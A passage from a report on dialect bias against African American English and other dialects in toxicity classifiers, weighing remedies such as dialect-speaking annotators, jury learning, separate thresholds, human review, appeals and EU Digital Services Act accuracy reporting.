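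Some gains also disappear on new data. Zhou and colleagues ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Training on the hardest third had cut false positives on AAE in the original dataset by almost a fifth, but it only reduced the difference on these tweets to 5.3 points. Relabelling reduced it to 3.7. Treating these differences as bias requires assuming that both groups wrote equally toxic tweets, as does Sap and colleagues' comparison on the same collection. AAE expressions also still raised the scores that the "unbiased" version of Detoxify gave to film reviews and interviews.

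A remedy may also leave the people it is meant to help less protected from abuse. Halevy and colleagues tested their system on hate speech in a combined dataset. The general classifier missed 52% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, and adding the specialist classifier raised this to 80%. For other tweets, the rate rose only from 53% to 55%. The false positive rate for AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%. Judged by false positives alone, this was the system's best result. Annotators may have wrongly labelled some of the missed tweets hateful, but probably not enough to explain such a large increase in misses.

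The 17 tweets the researchers read show one way this can happen. Three were abusive tweets that the dialect model had mistaken for AAE. At least two of those were aimed at Black people, including one that mocked them by imitating their speech. The general classifier had correctly flagged both, but the specialist cleared them, probably because its training data contained few examples of this kind of abuse. With a dialect threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.6, neither would have reached the specialist. But a stricter threshold would also have sent fewer genuine AAE tweets to the specialist, leaving more of them subject to the general classifier's mistakes.

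*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) proposes that developers measure how often a language model refuses harmless requests and how often it refuses harmful ones, and keep a change only if it improves one rate without worsening the other. This rule would also suit remedies for dialect bias. For a hostility classifier, it means measuring false positives and missed abuse separately for each dialect, with enough harmless and abusive posts in each. The Founta test set has 17 harmless AAE tweets, too few under this rule to justify adopting or rejecting a remedy.

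## Changing labels, thresholds and review

A platform that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it, and a developer who retrains one on labels from people who misread the posts will teach it the same mistakes. Both can still change who labels the posts, how high a score must be before the platform acts, and what happens to a post after that. Little of the evidence on these remedies comes from posts sorted by dialect, so much of what follows is extrapolation or arithmetic.

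### Annotators who speak the dialect

Hiring people who can read the dialect is the obvious way to address misread labels, but few of them work on the usual crowdwork sites. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, could not rely on those sites, so its team trained native speakers and had one for each language check quality. Arabic projects often assign texts at random to any native speaker of Arabic. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, examined 15 Arabic datasets and recommend sending the most strongly dialectal texts to speakers of that dialect first. This makes good use of a few people's time, and software identifies the dialect of such texts more reliably than that of less dialectal ones.

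Recruiting annotators by race or identity is easier, but it is a different remedy. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of US annotators label the same 25,500 news comments. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control group was neither. Each group rated every comment five times. The African American and control groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to label comments toxic. Compared with the control group, the African American group was more likely to label comments as threats (the odds were about 40% higher) and slightly less likely to label them as insults.

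Groups of annotators with similar totals can still disagree sharply about single comments, and many of the largest disagreements were about politics. One commenter said sarcastically that people would call a white man who shot two police officers mentally ill, not a terrorist. All the control annotators rated this toxic, none of the African American annotators did, and Perspective scored it 0.78. Another commenter pointed out that a news story had left out that a killer was black and the victims white. All the African American annotators rated this toxic, none of the control annotators did, and Perspective scored it 0.38.

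Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each group's labels. On *HateCheck*, the African American annotators' classifier had a 0.71 chance of ranking a hateful case above a harmless one, compared with 0.75 for the control group's and 0.79 for the LGBTQ group's. On ordinary news comments the order was reversed (0.91, 0.90 and 0.87). Neither test set's labels came from these groups, so the scores partly measure agreement with other people's judgement. Goyal and colleagues did not record whether anyone spoke AAE or whether any comment was written in it. The study is therefore weak evidence against hiring dialect speakers, though it suggests that hiring by race alone won't correct the labels, as Sap and colleagues had also found.

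Suvarna and colleagues had more success with a classifier trained only on labels from members of the group that each post was about. It beat every existing tool they tested by at least 5.5%. But they also scored all the tools against group members' labels, and only their own classifier had trained on posts from the same collection. The gain shows that a model can learn a community's view of posts about that community, but not whether it can learn how the community's dialect works.

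### Keeping disagreement

Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. Even *AfriHate*, which used native speakers, does this. Suppose two AAE speakers call a post harmless and three outsiders call it toxic. The majority label is "toxic", and it doesn't reflect the speakers' judgement. A developer can instead train the model, as Goyal and colleagues did, to predict the share of annotators who object, which is 0.6 in this example. A platform with a removal threshold of 0.7 would then leave the post up.

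The share still depends on who was asked. If one speaker and nine outsiders had split the same way, the share would be 0.9. Keeping the disagreement is useful, but a platform has to decide what to do with it.

How researchers treat disagreement among annotators affects how good a classifier seems to be. According to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), toxicity models typically scored 0.95 for ranking toxic posts above harmless ones. After researchers filtered out annotators' inconsistencies and counted their remaining disagreements, the score was at most 0.73, because no model can match both of two people who firmly disagree.

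### Letting a chosen jury decide

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the choice of judges explicit. Their system learns to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts a customer's rating. It then works as follows:

1. The operator divides 12 seats among groups, for example by race, gender and politics.
2. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and predicts each one's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4.
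3. It averages the 12 ratings, and repeats the draw 100 times.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. In the experiment, 1 or more counted as toxic.

In a hypothetical example, AAE speakers would rate a post 0.4 on average and other people would rate it 1.4. With four AAE speakers on the jury, the average is 1.07 and the system labels the post toxic. Replacing one of the other jurors with a fifth AAE speaker lowers the average to 0.98, which changes the label to harmless. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, so a user could see whose opinion the decision depended on.

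A conventional model's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 with jury learning. Most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators, which suggests that a single view attributed to Black annotators would represent them poorly. Across all annotators, group membership alone cut the error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding each person's own record cut it to 0.61.

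The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries and got 16 usable designs. These juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white people, and they changed 13.6% of the conventional model's verdicts. Nobody established that the new verdicts were better. Six moderators expected their juries to find more comments toxic, so a more diverse jury may not reduce false alarms. Moderators could not assign seats by dialect on the form, and an operator who wanted AAE speakers would need a dataset that records who speaks it.

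Gordon and colleagues acknowledge several risks. An operator who picks racist jurors gets a racist classifier. The method needs personal details about annotators, which could leak. A company could also blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility.

### The case for one standard

Jurors are harder to choose when the speech is political. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a tweet with a Black Lives Matter hashtag could automatically bring six Black jurors onto the jury. That may help with tweets about people's experiences of racism, but the movement's opponents also use the hashtag, and they would say the platform had let the other side decide. Candidates also need to know what the rules forbid before they post, which is hard if a rule's meaning changes with the jury. Such changes also make it easy to suspect favouritism.

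A community also has no single opinion that a platform could adopt. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), 375 people rated comments on news about LGBTQ issues, and politics divided them more than sexual orientation did. Agreement beyond chance was 0.45 between LGBTQ and other raters, about the same as among all raters (0.43). Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group did with Republicans.

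One way to keep a single standard without a simple vote is to correct for strict and lenient raters. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses a hate speech dataset whose makers had annotators answer ten questions about each comment. A statistical model then estimated the comment's severity, each question's difficulty and each rater's leniency together. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, it is

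log-odds of "yes" = severity − difficulty − leniency

If a comment's severity is 1 and the question's difficulty is 0, a rater with a leniency of 1 says "yes" half the time and one with a leniency of −1 says "yes" 88% of the time. The model attributes the difference to the raters and gives the comment the same severity in both cases. But it assumes that each rater is equally strict about everything. Someone who is strict only about AAE looks average overall, so their misreading of AAE still affects the comment's severity score.

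Detailed written criteria are another way to apply one standard. In a small comparison in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two annotators who labelled without criteria rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5, and one of them found much of the AAE hard to understand. Two who had trained with criteria for five hours rated theirs at 4.5 and 4, but this doesn't show that their labels were more accurate. One of them explained that it didn't matter if phrases were used differently, as long as some people would see them as aggressive. Under criteria like that, outsiders' misreadings count as correct labels.

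Another objection, reported by Stanford HAI, is that precise definitions can lead annotators to suppress their real views and give the "right" answer. This would be a serious flaw in a survey of public opinion, but it is closer to an advantage in rule enforcement, because moderators should apply the rule rather than their personal taste.

A platform can avoid much of the conflict by deciding what a post means separately from whether the rules allow it. People who speak the dialect are the best judges of meaning, and the same rule can apply to everyone, just as a court hires interpreters but applies one law to all. This works well for "they be lying about the budget", where only the grammar is unfamiliar. It works less well for a reclaimed slur in a public argument, because people who understand what it means still disagree about whether it should stay up.

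### Separate thresholds

A platform can change a threshold without retraining the classifier. In the invented example based on Meta's regional thresholds, the classifier scored comments in one dialect 1 too high on the log-odds scale, so a threshold of 25% hid 10,247 of every 100,000 harmless comments in that dialect, compared with 2,654 in the other. If the platform raises the threshold for that dialect by 1 on the same scale, to about 48%, the number of harmless comments hidden in it also falls to 2,654 per 100,000.

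A higher threshold for dialect comments does no harm if the classifier scores hostile and harmless ones too high by the same amount. If it overrates only the harmless ones, the higher threshold lets abuse through. Suppose the log-odds of hostile comments average 0, with the same spread as the harmless ones (a standard deviation of 1.5). Detection then falls from 77% to 53%, leaving the dialect's speakers less protected. No threshold helps when a classifier barely distinguishes hostile from harmless posts, as Sabadin and colleagues found for three guard models on Hindi written in Latin letters.

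### When fairness measures conflict

A platform that sets thresholds by group also has to decide which error rates to make equal. It can't always equalise all of them, for a reason that follows from simple counting. Let *p* be the share of posts that are hostile, TPR the share of those that the classifier catches (the detection rate), FPR the false positive rate, and PPV the share of flags that are right. Right flags make up *p* × TPR of all posts, and wrong flags make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is therefore

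(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR)

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Suppose that in both groups, half of the flags are correct and the classifier catches 80% of hostile posts. If 5% of the first group's posts and 10% of the second group's are hostile, the false positive rates must be 4.2% and 8.9%. The table shows this outcome and two alternatives for the second group, per 1,000 posts.

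| | First group | Second group: same detection and share of flags right | Second group: same detection and false positive rate | Second group: same false positive rate and share of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile posts caught | 40 | 80 | 80 | 38 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 40 | 80 | 38 | 38 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 38% |
| Share of flags right | 50% | 50% | 68% | 50% |
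| False positive rate | 4.2% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

In each version for the second group, one measure differs from the first group's. The conflict disappears only if both groups are equally hostile or the classifier never flags a harmless post. Otherwise, the platform has to choose which measure to prioritize. For removals, there is a strong case for putting the false positive rate first, because it is the risk that someone who has done nothing wrong will have a post removed.

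A company could cite this arithmetic to defend a gap between dialects as unavoidable. The defence holds only if the groups really differ in hostility, and biased labels can create the appearance of a difference. Suppose 5% of each group's posts are hostile, but annotators also label 50 of the second group's 950 harmless posts hostile. Its labelled rate of hostility is then 10%. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 posts labelled hostile and 80 others, so the company reports a false positive rate of 8.9%, which matches the formula. But if 40 of the 80 flags on posts labelled hostile fall on mislabelled ones, the classifier has flagged 120 of the 950 harmless posts. The true false positive rate is 12.6%, three times the first group's, and only a quarter of the flags are correct.

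Real labels can distort this calculation much more. Annotators of the Founta data labelled 84% of AAE tweets toxic and 26% of the others. With those shares, and the other two measures equal, the false positive rate would have to be 15 times as high for AAE to satisfy the formula. The formula cannot justify a gap between dialects on matched sentences, because the auditor has included the same numbers of hostile and harmless texts in each dialect.

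### Guessing the writer's dialect

A platform has to identify which posts are in a dialect before it can apply that dialect's threshold. Zhou and colleagues sometimes assigned a tweet to the variety that the 2016 vocabulary model rated most probable. Under that rule, a tweet with a 40% probability of AAE and 35% of White-aligned English would get the AAE threshold. If a detector recognised 70% of the posts in the misread dialect from the earlier example, the platform would still hide about 4,900 of every 100,000 harmless posts in that dialect, nearly twice as many as in the other. The remaining errors would fall on people whose dialect is least conspicuous. Abusers could also add a few slang words to get the more lenient threshold.

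Setting the thresholds requires posts reliably labelled for both hostility and dialect. In 2020, Xia and colleagues knew of no dataset labelled for both toxicity and AAE, so they and others used estimates of dialect instead.

A stored guess about someone's dialect can amount to a guess about their race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (Article 9) generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin without a ground such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data from which others can infer a sensitive trait. An AAE or Palestinian Arabic score attached to an account might well be covered. In the United States, a 1991 law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on job tests according to race. A platform with dialect thresholds could expect opponents to draw the comparison, although the law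 doesn't apply to moderation and dialect isn't race.

A platform can avoid some of these problems by estimating dialect only in an audit. It would measure both error rates for each dialect on a test sample, use those rates to choose one threshold for everyone, and keep no dialect score for any user. This can't close the gap between dialects, but a higher common threshold reduces the number of people affected.

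Readers could also set their own thresholds. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people whether they wanted to see particular comments. A single Perspective threshold matched people's wishes 37% of the time and personal thresholds 68%, which the researchers report as an 86% increase. Each person rated only 20 comments, and the researchers seem to have chosen and tested the thresholds on those same comments, so chance probably explains part of the gain. Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Setting them by age raised accuracy by 21%, and setting them by race lowered it by 3%.

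These are groups of readers, whereas dialect bias concerns the writer. A personal filter has the advantage of not silencing anyone for the whole platform. But if the classifier overrates the toxicity of a dialect, every reader's filter will still hide more posts by its speakers than the reader intended.

### Human review and context

Human review can undo wrong flags if the reviewers understand the posts. For the second group in the table's first version, the classifier flags 160 posts, 80 of them wrongly. If a reviewer recognises 90% of the mistakes, 8 harmless posts stay removed, compared with 40 if the reviewer doesn't know the dialect and recognises only half. Neither reviewer will see the 20 hostile posts that the classifier didn't flag.

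Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. For dialect, relying on uncertainty is risky because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%. A platform that automatically removed everything above 90% and had people check only the middle scores would never show that sentence to a reviewer. It would be better to have dialect speakers also check a random sample of the high scores.

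Telling annotators about dialect changed their labels in the 2019 experiment. In another study, reframed guidelines made people less likely to silence accounts of racism. Neither study tested professional moderators working quickly.

More context can help a reviewer, but it doesn't reliably make posts look less toxic. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a comment before and a reply after each post, then showed annotators the post alone and in this conversation. Context moved ratings of posts about Black people, Muslims and women towards "toxic" and ratings of posts about the other groups towards "non-toxic". With context, group members and outsiders agreed more often about posts concerning Black and Asian people, and less often about the rest. Existing moderation tools were less accurate on posts with context, averaging 59.6%, compared with 63.6% on the whole collection. The conversations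 were artificial, so the figures may not carry over to real threads, but the results suggest that simply adding the thread to a classifier's input could make it less accurate.

### Appeals

An appeal lets the writer supply the missing context. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give its reasons and state whether it used automated means (Article 17). Users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone (Article 20). This prohibits fully automated rejection of an appeal, as happened in the Al-Shifa Hospital case. The Act requires "appropriately qualified" staff to supervise these decisions but does not specify that they must know the writer's dialect.

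Appeals help only the people who make them, and a joke about tonight's debate is worth little if it is restored next week. Appeals are also a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a platform removes 200 posts in each of two dialects, 50 wrongly in the first and 100 wrongly in the second. If 20% of the writers whose posts were wrongly removed appeal in the first dialect and 5% in the second, and all of them win, the platform reverses 10 removals in the first and 5 in the second. Counting reversals would then suggest that the platform made half as many mistakes in the second dialect, when it made twice as many. Speakers of the second dialect may appeal less because they have learned not to expect a fair hearing.

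### Suggesting different words

A platform can also ask writers to reconsider before they post. Since 2019, Instagram has shown writers a warning when their comment resembles others that users have reported. Kumar and colleagues tested the feature by posting 200 comments to an account with no audience. The warning appeared for 41 of 150 comments that people had rated very toxic and for none of 50 that they had rated harmless. With only 50 harmless comments, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the researchers did not select any comments for dialect.

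A false alarm does less harm here than a wrongful removal because the writer can ignore it, but it still does some. At the false positive rates in the table, someone who posts 100 harmless comments would see about four warnings if they belong to one group and nine if they belong to the other, and could reasonably conclude that the platform dislikes the way they write.

The automatic rewriting that Habibi and colleagues proposed goes further than a warning, but they tested it in a simulation in which no writer saw the new wording. Whether the platform offers the rewrite or imposes it matters a great deal to dialect speakers. Writers who are offered a rewrite can reject one that turns harmless AAE into MAE, whereas a forced rewrite would publish the classifier's mistake under their names.

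### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders can judge these remedies only if platforms publish error rates, and the Digital Services Act requires something close to this. Article 15 requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states. They must also report the number of moderators for each language and their linguistic expertise.

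That breakdown does not separate dialects. A platform gives one figure for English, including AAE and Nigerian Pidgin, and one for German, including Bavarian. It need not give any for Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak, because Arabic is not an official language of any member state. A figure for a whole language can easily hide poor performance on a dialect. If 5% of the German prompts in the image-prompt audit had been Bavarian, the overall detection rate for OpenAI's service would have been 31.5%, close to the 31.9% for standard German and well above the 24.1% for Bavarian.

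The Act doesn't define the indicators either. A platform could report the share of removals it reversed on appeal, which has the distortion described above, or an overall accuracy figure that combines false alarms with missed abuse.

Article 34 could apply to dialects, though less directly. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to freedom of expression and from their moderation systems, and to take "specific regional or linguistic aspects" into account. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. A regulator could reasonably read these duties as covering a classifier's errors on a dialect, but the text sets no test or maximum error rate. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require performance figures by language in the risk assessments, and recommend that developers and platforms measure both kinds of error for each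 dialect.

Such figures would be reliable only with enough posts from each dialect. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten dialects and an auditor tests 100 posts in each, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 percentage points by chance alone. To reliably detect one dialect with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, the auditor needs about 200 posts per dialect. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The auditor needs that many harmless posts per dialect to measure false alarms and the same number of hostile posts to measure missed abuse.
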